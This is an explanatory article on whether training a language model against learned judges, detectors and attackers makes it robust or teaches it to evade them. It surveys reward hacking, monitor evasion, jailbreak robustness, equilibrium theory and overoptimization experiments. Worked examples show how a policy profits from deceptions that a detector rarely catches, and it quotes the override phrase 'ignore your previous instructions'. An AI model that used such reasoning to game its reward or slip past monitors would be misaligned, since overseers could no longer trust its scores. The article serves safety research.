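# Does adversarial training against a learned critic harden a policy or teach it to evade the critic?

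## What a learned critic is and what it would mean to evade it

Developers of language models often train one model with the help of another, which grades the first model's answers or tries to make it fail. For example, a company might have a chatbot that answers medical questions and sometimes invents facts. Paying doctors to read every answer would be too expensive, so the company uses a second model to score each answer between 0 and 1, with a low score for anything that looks invented. It then trains the chatbot to get high scores. On the first day, the second model gives low scores to 30 of every 100 answers, but some weeks later it gives a low score to only one in 100.

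The chatbot may have stopped inventing facts, or it may still invent them in a form that the second model misses, perhaps with a plausible-looking reference attached or in a measured tone that happens to raise the score. Both chatbots would get the same scores, so the company cannot tell from the scores which one it has. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) makes this point and concludes that anyone who uses a monitor in training also needs a check on behaviour from outside the training loop.

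### Training on a critic's score

The *policy* is the model whose behaviour is meant to improve. The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number for each (the reward), and shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat's policy is the rule that turns a temperature into a decision about the heater. The rule starts out random and becomes sensible over many rounds of trial and error. In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature and the whole response takes the place of the decision about the heater, so the policy is the probability that the model gives to each possible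 response.

No instrument can measure whether a medical answer is honest the way a thermometer measures temperature, so training can use a *critic*, which is any learned model whose objections or scores supply the policy's training signal. In a typical round, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the higher-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm uses only the scores, so if an invented fact with a reference attached scores 0.9 and an honest admission of ignorance scores 0.6, the invented fact becomes more probable.

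This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes, the system is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers wrote it, but that objective differs from what they wanted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies the term both to exploiting a learned reward, which involves a critic, and to behaviour that does not, such as gaming the visible tests in a coding task or tampering with the environment in which a program runs. It warns against combining these different behaviours into one rate.

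Lambert distinguishes exploiting a critic from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Testing on new examples exposes overfitting because the model's scores drop on the same measure, but a model that exploits its critic keeps scoring well because the measure itself is faulty. If the medical company tested its chatbot on ten thousand new questions and scored the answers with the same second model, it would learn nothing about whether the facts in them were true.

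Developers usually take one precaution, the *KL penalty*, a training cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model. In the standard form, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the critic's score for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often produces responses that the starting model would almost never produce.

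Suppose the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1, and the critic, which scores answers from 0 to 1, wrongly gives top marks to two kinds of answer. One is a confident manner that the starting model already adopts in one answer out of 20, and the other is a garbled string that it would produce once in a million. A policy that always adopts the confident manner has a KL of log 20, about 3, so its penalty is 0.3. A policy that always produces the garbled string has a KL of log 1,000,000, about 14, so its penalty is 1.4, which is more than any possible gain in score. The penalty therefore rules out switching entirely to the garbled string, but switching to the confident manner is still worthwhile whenever it raises the score by more than 0.3. Because the penalty measures how far the policy has moved, it also applies to real improvements.

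### Attackers and judges

The second model in the medical example is a *judge*, a critic that scores the policy's outputs. A judge can be a reward model, which learns from human choices between pairs of answers, or an ordinary language model that follows written grading instructions. A *detector* is a judge that looks for one fault, such as lying, in the policy's text or in its internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing a response.

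An *attacker* writes inputs meant to make the policy fail. It might phrase a question to draw out forbidden instructions (a jailbreak), or plant a command in a web page that an AI agent will read (a prompt injection). The policy has to satisfy a judge and withstand an attacker. Debate has elements of both. In the version that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes, an opponent argues that the policy's answer is wrong, and a judge reads both sides before setting the reward. The opponent counts as a critic, though its objections affect the policy only through the judge's verdict.

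Evasion is a direct danger with a judge because the policy writes what the judge scores. Training searches for responses that the judge accepts, and a bad response that it accepts gets as much reward as a good one. If the bad ones are easier to reach, training will probably find them first. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, define monitor evasion along these lines, as learning to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy. They distinguish two types for detectors that read activations. In *semantic evasion*, the policy exploits mistakes that the detector was already making before training. In *representation evasion*, the policy's activations shift until the detector misses what it would previously have caught.

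An attacker is usually rewarded when the policy fails, so it gives no favourable score that the policy could learn to exploit. The policy can still evade it by learning to resist only familiar attacks, because the attacker's inputs may cover only a small part of the ways in which the policy can fail. If nearly all of them contain some version of "ignore your previous instructions", the easiest solution is to refuse anything with that phrase in it, which leaves the policy as vulnerable as before to a command that looks like a line in an invoice. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper on automated attackers, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in models trained on limited collections of attacks, which overfit to the patterns in the collection and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

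In practice the two roles overlap, because something has to decide whether an attack worked. Sometimes a simple program can do this, for example by checking whether the agent sent a file. When a model grades the policy's reply instead, training against an attacker also involves training against a judge, and the policy can lower its recorded failures by writing replies that the judge misgrades. The policy could also withstand every attack by refusing every request. Wallace and colleagues guard against this by rewarding the defending model for finishing its original task as well as for resisting the attack.

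A policy *hardens* when its real failures fall and the fall persists under critics that had no part in its training. It *evades* the training critic when the failures that critic reports fall without a matching fall in real failures. Neither word implies intention on the policy's part, and one training run can produce some of each. Suppose doctors found 30 inventions per 100 of the medical chatbot's answers at the start of training and 15 at the end, while the judge's count went from 30 to 1. Real failures fell by 15 points and reported failures by 29, so the 14-point difference is evasion.

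Measuring evasion requires a baseline, because every judge makes mistakes before the policy has had any chance to exploit them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts the answers that the judge accepts but that are wrong by an independent standard, and measures evasion as the rise in that count since the first training step.

### Three claims about robustness

The usual measure for attackers is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that make the policy fail. This rate depends heavily on how people count successes and attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate should measure how often attacks meet the true criterion of success, and that the judge used to score them is often a poor proxy for that criterion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a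 common version of the rate counts requests instead of attempts, and treats a request as a success if any one of K attempts succeeds. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore reaches a success rate of about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the policy has not changed.

If the rate has been measured correctly and has dropped, people say that the model is robust, and they may mean any of three things.

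They may mean robustness to a *fixed attack distribution*, a set or source of attacks that does not change in response to the policy. Examples are a published list of jailbreaks and a program that fills in templates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object to calling a defence robust on this evidence. They argue that defeating one fixed strategy is usually straightforward, and that the attacks on such lists were included because they worked against earlier models.

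They may mean robustness to the critic as it was during training. A *frozen critic* has weights that do not change while the policy trains, so the policy faces a single opponent throughout. A *co-trained critic* is updated in response to the policy as the policy trains, so the policy faces a succession of versions. In both cases the claim covers more than a fixed list of inputs, since an attacker can compose new inputs on the spot, but it covers only the behaviors the critic had learned by the time training stopped.

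Or they may mean robustness to a critic that can go on learning. This claim matters most once a model is in use, because the released policy stays fixed while attackers see what fails and revise their attacks. The fixed-distribution claim concerns the success rate of one set of attacks, the training-critic claim concerns that of one attacker, and this claim concerns that of the strongest attacker anyone could train within a given budget. That attacker does at least as well as any other within the same budget, so robustness to it implies the two weaker kinds of robustness, but not the reverse. (Training for it directly is a min-max problem, in which the policy minimises the success rate that the best attacker maximises.) How large the budget should be is debatable. Nasr and colleagues set it high. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day has no real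 claim to computational security.

The same three readings apply to judges. A policy can do well on a fixed set of graded tests, according to the judge that trained it, or according to a judge that people keep improving with examples of the policy's mistakes.

The invented figures below show how much the readings can differ. A developer hardens the same starting model in two ways, producing policies A and B. Each figure is an attack success rate, measured with one attempt per request and the same reliable check of whether the attack succeeded.

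| Source of the attacks | Starting model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 known attacks, unchanged throughout | 40% | 2% | 6% |
| The attacker from training, in its final version | 50% | 3% | 9% |
| A new attacker that trains against the model in that column | 65% | 62% | 18% |

Only policy B hardened, although it looks slightly worse than policy A in the first two rows. Policy A passes the test on known attacks almost perfectly and beats the attacker that trained it, so a report with only those two rows would recommend it. But against an attacker with time to adapt to it, A is about as weak as the starting model, as one would expect of a policy that spots familiar attacks by their wording. Without the starting model's 65%, readers couldn't tell whether A's 62% was a large improvement or almost none.

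### Three checks

The most direct check is a *gold standard*, a measure of true quality that is kept out of the policy's training. This is easy to get in mathematics, where a program can compare the policy's final answer with a reference answer. Kenton and colleagues use reference answers to measure what happens when a judge alone sets the reward. If the judge's scores rise while the share of correct answers falls, the policy is exploiting the judge. Where no reference answers exist, researchers sometimes use a large model as the standard. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this practice to Gao and colleagues (2023), who replaced human feedback with a large "gold" reward model and trained a smaller one to imitate it. The two models can then be compared exactly, though people might not agree with the large one. A more awkward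 limit is that the cleanest measurements come from tasks that don't need a critic, because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, a developer who had true labels would simply train on them.

An easier check is a *held-out critic*, or a held-out set of attacks, which the developer uses only after training. In a simple version that Lambert describes, the developer splits the human preference data in half, fits one reward model to each half, trains the policy on one model's scores and watches the other's. A critic kept for checking cannot also be used for training. The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats this as a question of how to divide measures between the two uses, because imperfect measures of good behaviour are much more useful for evaluation if they have had no role in training. Keeping a critic out of training does not guarantee that it stays reliable, either;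 another forum post is titled *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. Two critics with similar data and similar architecture are likely to share blind spots, so a policy that evades one may evade both. If a held-out critic still finds fault, that is therefore better evidence than if it finds none. Held-out attacks have the same limitation, and their value depends largely on how much they differ from the training attacks. A new example of a known trick tests less than a kind of task that the policy never met in training.

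The last check is a *fresh attacker*, trained from scratch against the finished policy. Of the three checks, it most directly tests robustness to a critic that can keep learning. If the fresh attacker succeeds, the claim of robustness is false, whatever the earlier tests found. If it fails, the policy may be robust, or the attacker may have had too little training or too poor a method. Running the same attacker with the same budget against the starting model helps separate these explanations, because if it can't break that model either, its failure against the hardened one isn't evidence of robustness. For a policy that learned from a judge, the counterpart is a new judge trained on the finished policy's outputs, after someone has used a gold standard to label which of them are bad.

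## What theory predicts when a policy is optimised against a critic

Theory gives two answers that seem to conflict, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the critic. In game theory, the policy and the critic both keep improving, and if they reach an equilibrium, the policy has hardened. In the theory of proxy rewards, the policy optimises a fixed score that differs slightly from what people want, and nearly every such score leaves room for evasion.

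### The min-max objective

The standard objective of adversarial training comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels of a picture can make a network mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express training against such changes as

min over θ of E_(x,y)∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

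x is a picture and y its correct label, both drawn from the data D, and θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network mislabels the changed picture. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the change that makes the loss largest for each picture. E is the average of these losses, and training adjusts θ to make it as small as possible.

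In practice, training alternates between finding a damaging change to the picture against the current weights and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that this adjustment reduces the worst-case loss, provided the attacker has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the loss fell steadily in their experiments.

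If the final loss is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network, because the loss already reflects the worst of them. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S. One network was trained to read handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could slightly exceed 0.3. Training may also end with a loss far from zero. Another network, trained on small colour photographs, classified 87.3% of the unchanged pictures correctly, but only 45.8% under the strongest attack.

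The guarantee also depends on solving the inner problem. If the attacker misses the most damaging change, the loss it finds is below the true worst case, and reducing that loss need not reduce the worst case. Mądry and colleagues saw networks evade their critic in this way when they trained them against an attack that changes the picture in a single step. The networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples the attack produced, and with large ε they had no robustness to an attacker that took many small steps.

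The many-step attacker was a much better approximation. For five pictures from each dataset, Mądry and colleagues restarted its search from 100,000 random points, and the searches ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method using the same gradient information would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. That evidence doesn't carry over to language models, because a chatbot's S contains every text that a user might send, and an attacker can't change a sentence in arbitrarily small steps as it can a pixel.

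The formula takes the correct label y as given, which is reasonable for a picture of a seven. But a critic that grades honesty has no correct label for most answers, so its verdict may be wrong even if the optimisation is perfect.

### When fooling the critic requires being good

In one well-known design, the policy's whole objective is to fool the critic, and yet in theory it can succeed fully only by becoming good. This is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator produces artificial examples, such as pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given example is real. The generator is the policy and the discriminator is a co-trained critic. They play the game

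min over G, max over D of E_x∼p_data [log D(x)] + E_x∼p_g [log(1 − D(x))]

where G is the generator, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate that x is real, p_data is the distribution of real examples and p_g is the distribution of the generator's output. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose the medical company trains its chatbot this way, with doctors' answers as the real examples. If 10% of the doctors' answers admit uncertainty but only 2% of the chatbot's do, the best discriminator gives such an answer a score of 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. If 0.1% of the doctors' answers and 10% of the chatbot's contain an invented reference, it gives those answers about 0.01. The chatbot therefore gains by admitting uncertainty more often and inventing fewer references, and each change stops helping once the chatbot's rate matches the doctors'.

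Goodfellow and colleagues prove the general case by substituting the optimal discriminator D* into the game. The generator then minimises −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data ‖ p_g), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The only optimum is therefore p_g = p_data, where the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input.

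The proof that training reaches this point assumes that both models have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that each update changes the output distribution itself by a small amount. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states the last condition as updating both players "directly in function space", whereas real training adjusts network weights. Real training also updates the discriminator only a little at a time. Goodfellow and colleagues gave it one step for each generator step, and they warn that a generator trained too far ahead of the discriminator can collapse into producing a few outputs repeatedly. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that when the discriminator falls short of its optimum, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the divergence, which is the same weakness as training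 against an attacker that misses the worst attack.

The argument fails if the discriminator is frozen, even if it was optimal at the time. The generator can then maximise its score by always producing the highest-scoring output. In the medical example, the chatbot would end up admitting uncertainty in every answer, rather than in 10% as the doctors do, because the score of 0.83 would not fall as such answers became too common. The argument also depends on a supply of doctors' answers, which serve as the discriminator's standard. A chatbot that matched them perfectly would therefore make the same mistakes as the doctors, equally often.

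### An equilibrium theorem for language models

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about attackers. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one language model writes prompts as the attacker and replies to them as the defender, and a judge scores each exchange. In the idealised game, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The defender maximises the average score and the attacker minimises it.

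The theorem concerns a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. At any such equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. To see why, suppose some prompt drew an unsafe reply. The attacker could lower the defender's average score to −1 by always sending that prompt, so at equilibrium the average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the policies would not be at equilibrium.

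The theorem's proof rests on several assumptions, including that the defender can refuse every request. But Self-RedTeam's reward penalises refusals of harmless requests, to keep the defender useful. Liu and colleagues treat this and other additions as rules that limit which policies each side may use, and they state that the theorem still applies. However, a rule against refusing harmless requests excludes the always-refusing defender, so the proof needs a replacement, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one. Whether training can produce a model that tells harmful requests from harmless ones under attack is a large part of what the theorem was supposed to settle.

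The proof also treats the defender's reply to a prompt as fixed, but language models sample their replies. With sampling, the same reasoning shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, a defender could meet that condition by giving an excellent reply 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites prompts from a fixed collection and loses reward if it changes a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse, so it may never produce some kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. They report lower attack success rates in their experiments, but the theorem explains those only if training came close to an equilibrium.

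In the theorem, "safe" means that the judge gives a score of at least 0. A defender can therefore be at a perfect equilibrium while producing harmful replies that the judge passes.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

The judge's score is a *proxy*, a stand-in for the reward that people actually care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make a policy worse. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its average under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

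J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes the policy worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

This is a very demanding standard, as an invented judge for the medical chatbot shows.

| Type of answer | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 1 | 1 |
| Admits ignorance | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 |

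The judge ranks the three types of answer correctly, and its only error is to score an admission of ignorance slightly too low, at 0.5 instead of 0.6. Yet this error is enough for it to give a worse chatbot a higher score. A chatbot that gives correct answers 55% of the time and inventions 45% of the time has a score and a true value of 0.55, so it outscores one that always admits ignorance, whose true value is 0.6. The problem disappears only if admitting ignorance scores exactly 0.6. At 0.59, for example, a chatbot with 59.5% correct answers and 40.5% inventions would still have the higher score and the lower true value.

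Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies in the same order or when one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered. Finite sets of policies are an exception. If the chatbot had to give one type of answer every time, there would be only three policies, and the judge in the table would be unhackable. The exception doesn't apply to language models, because training moves their probabilities by small amounts in all directions.

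The theorem shows that a bad step exists, but training may never take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict. For example, it treats a proxy as flawed if it gives an excellent policy a low score, even when training is unlikely to find that policy. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend validating any policy trained on one before it is deployed.

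Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that allows for imperfect proxies. They start from a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over what that policy does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition does not cover every case of evasion. The chatbot whose real inventions fell from 30 to 15 per 100 answers partly evaded its judge but did not hack the reward in this sense.

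One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a shorter total commute and the proxy is average speed, which are correlated when everyone drives normally. The policy that optimised speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,400. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp forever, so the correlation gave no information about what would happen if a car did.

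From this, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a bound on how much a policy really improves. Let g be its gain in true reward over the base policy and g̃ its gain on the proxy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

g ≥ (1/r) · ( g̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

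The bound supports penalising movement away from the starting model, but using χ² instead of the usual KL divergence. In the earlier example, √χ² is about 4.4 for the confident manner and about 1,000 for the garbled string, while KL is about 3 and 14, so a χ² penalty discourages the garbled string far more strongly. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried both penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward, the choice of penalty mattered less than having one at all. The base policy scored 16.37, while training scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ².

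The usual penalty is less reliable for agents that act over many steps, because it compares individual actions and small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy by that measure, but its patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations the policy reached worked much better.

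### An example with a lie detector

A small invented example combines the two kinds of theory. A detector reads each of a policy's answers. An honest answer earns 1, a deception that the detector misses earns 2, and a deception that it catches earns −1. If the detector catches a given form of deception at rate d, that form earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is more than 1 whenever d is below 1/3. The detector therefore needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching each form of deception the policy can find.

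Suppose the starting model's deceptions take a common form, which the detector catches 95% of the time, and a rare form, which it catches 10% of the time. The common form earns an average reward of −0.85 and the rare form earns 1.7. Out of 100,000 answers from the starting model, 99,900 are honest, 99 use the common form and one uses the rare form. The detector catches about 94% of the deceptions in that mixture. Putting 94% into the formula gives an average reward of about −0.8 for deception, but that estimate holds only if the mixture stays the same. If the policy moves entirely to the rare form, the same detector, with the same weights, catches 10% of its deceptions.

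Whether the policy moves to the rare form depends on exploration, since training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. At a rate of one in 100,000, a run that samples 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing the rare form at least once, while a run that samples 500,000 is almost certain to. Nine times out of ten the rare answer then earns 2 where other answers earn 1, and training makes it more probable. If the policy is honest at the end of a short run, the detector may therefore be good, or the run may have sampled too few answers to find the rare form. A KL penalty can also outweigh the gain from switching. Switching entirely to the rare form has a KL of log 100,000, about 11.5, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 1.15, more than the gain of 0.7 over honesty. With β at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.58, less than the gain.

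The developer could punish caught deception more harshly. If a caught deception earned −10, the rare form would earn 0.8, less than honesty. But if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, honesty would earn only 0.45, and the rare form would again earn more.

Retraining the detector addresses the cause. If it then catches the rare form 90% of the time and is otherwise unchanged, the rare form earns −0.7 and honesty becomes the highest-earning of the three choices. This reverses the policy's incentive, even though the detector's average accuracy on the starting model's mixture rises only from 94.2% to 95.0%, a difference that would look like noise in most evaluations.

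The new detector needs correctly labelled examples, and the old one can't supply them. Out of 1,000 answers with the rare form, the old detector would label 900 as honest, and a detector trained on those labels would learn to pass them. Someone has to find the errors by other means, a role the doctors' answers played in the GAN. Evasion makes this easier in one respect, because once the policy uses the rare form often, even a small random sample of its answers will contain many examples.

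### What theory leaves to experiment

Even with good labels, training may go in circles. Suppose that learning to catch the rare form makes the detector worse at catching the common one, so that it now catches the rare form 95% of the time and the common form 10% of the time. The policy goes back to the common form, the developer retrains the detector, and the policy switches again. If training instead picked one of the two detectors at random for each answer, each form would face an average detection rate of 52.5% and receive an average reward of about 0.4, so honesty would get the highest reward. Updating each side against the other's latest version may never reach this solution. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular training method reaches the solution that equilibrium theorems describe.

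Critics also have limited abilities. Suppose that the detector can't distinguish some form of deception from honesty, so it flags both at the same rate f. Honesty then earns 1 − 2f and the deception earns 2 − 3f, which is 1 − f more. Making the detector stricter narrows this difference but eliminates it only if the detector flags everything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that every learned judge has blind spots of this kind, because it compresses many qualities into one score and may score a valid proof and a fabricated one the same. The survey also suggests that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis, and it conflicts with what the GAN theorem would suggest, but the theorem assumes a critic with no such limits. How much a real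 critic misses, and how easily a policy finds what it misses, are empirical questions.

Finally, the reward may be wrong because the labels are wrong. If the doctors who label the medical answers are fooled by a certain kind of invented claim, the detector will learn from their labels to pass it. Answers containing such claims will keep getting a reward close to 2 however often the developer retrains the detector. A better detector will pass them more reliably, because it reproduces the doctors' judgement more faithfully.

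## Experiments with a frozen judge and a hidden gold standard

An experimenter can measure how much a judge misses, and how soon a policy finds it, by training the policy on a frozen judge and tracking the gap between the judge's scores and a gold standard's scores for the policy's answers at intervals during training. The gold standard is an answer key or a large model whose verdicts are treated as correct. The judge is a weaker model, often trained to imitate the gold standard from a limited number of examples.

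Kenton and colleagues use this design as the baseline for their debate experiments. It also works for detectors of a single fault, such as lying.

### Where the true score peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the design that later experiments followed. Its gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each judge, both by reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

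With both methods the gold standard's score rose at first and later fell, while the judge's score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, scaled so that the starting model scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation improves the gold score, and β is the rate at which the judge's errors reduce that improvement.

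Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling (both values are invented). The gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and the KL is 6.25. Since the KL of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.4. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The gold score therefore peaks at about 1.8, where d is about 4.5 and the KL is about 20. If training continues to a KL of about 148, the whole gain is lost. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the starting model, but the judge's score doesn't show the peak or the decline.

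Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a harder test, predicting the results up to n = 60,000 after they chose it from data with n up to 1,000.

Larger judges did better. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted judges of every size, so a larger judge's advantage appears as a smaller β. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL at the peak, from 20 to 41, and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 2.2. But the formula peaks for any β above zero, so a better judge only postpones the decline. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

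The KL penalty didn't change the relation between KL and gold score. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds, a developer needs the gold standard to find where the gold score peaks and set the penalty correctly.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the judge's scores can't explain the decline in true quality. Suppose that the judge's score is the true quality plus an error of this kind, with a quarter of the variance of true quality. A response that scores one point higher is then 0.8 points better on average, however high the scores go. Optimisation would raise true quality by less than it raised the score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that their judges' errors must have had some other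 form. The errors may be correlated with features of a response that the policy can learn to produce.

How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on how much data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold standard of 70 billion parameters, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with

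√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL the policy may use. They first derived this for an idealised problem, in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve, and it then explained at least 97% of the variation in their measurements. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. When K is not the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, and the attainable gain by only about 22%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so their result doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning.

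The decline can also occur without a separate judge, in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A fixed set of human choices can therefore have the same weakness as a fixed judge.

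### Judges that reason before they score

The judges in these experiments produce a score without any explanation. Many current judges are language models that write out their reasoning first, which might make them harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested both kinds. (They are a different group from the one behind Self-RedTeam.)

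The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general user instructions from 0 to 9. The judges started as Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to produce only the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for matching its scores. Each judge trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

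With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the highest possible score, 9, but by the end of training the gold standard's scores had dropped severely for all the policies. Larger judges delayed the drop and raised the peak, as the curves from 2022 would suggest, but even the largest didn't prevent it. Larger judges make fewer errors, but a single error is enough if the policy can exploit it on most prompts.

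Liu and colleagues also tried the KL penalty, with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. They set its weight to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy hacked the judge every time. A weight low enough to allow real improvement may also allow an easy exploit, like the confident manner in the medical example.

The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and ended very high. A far larger model that had never directly rewarded these policies rated them as excellent.

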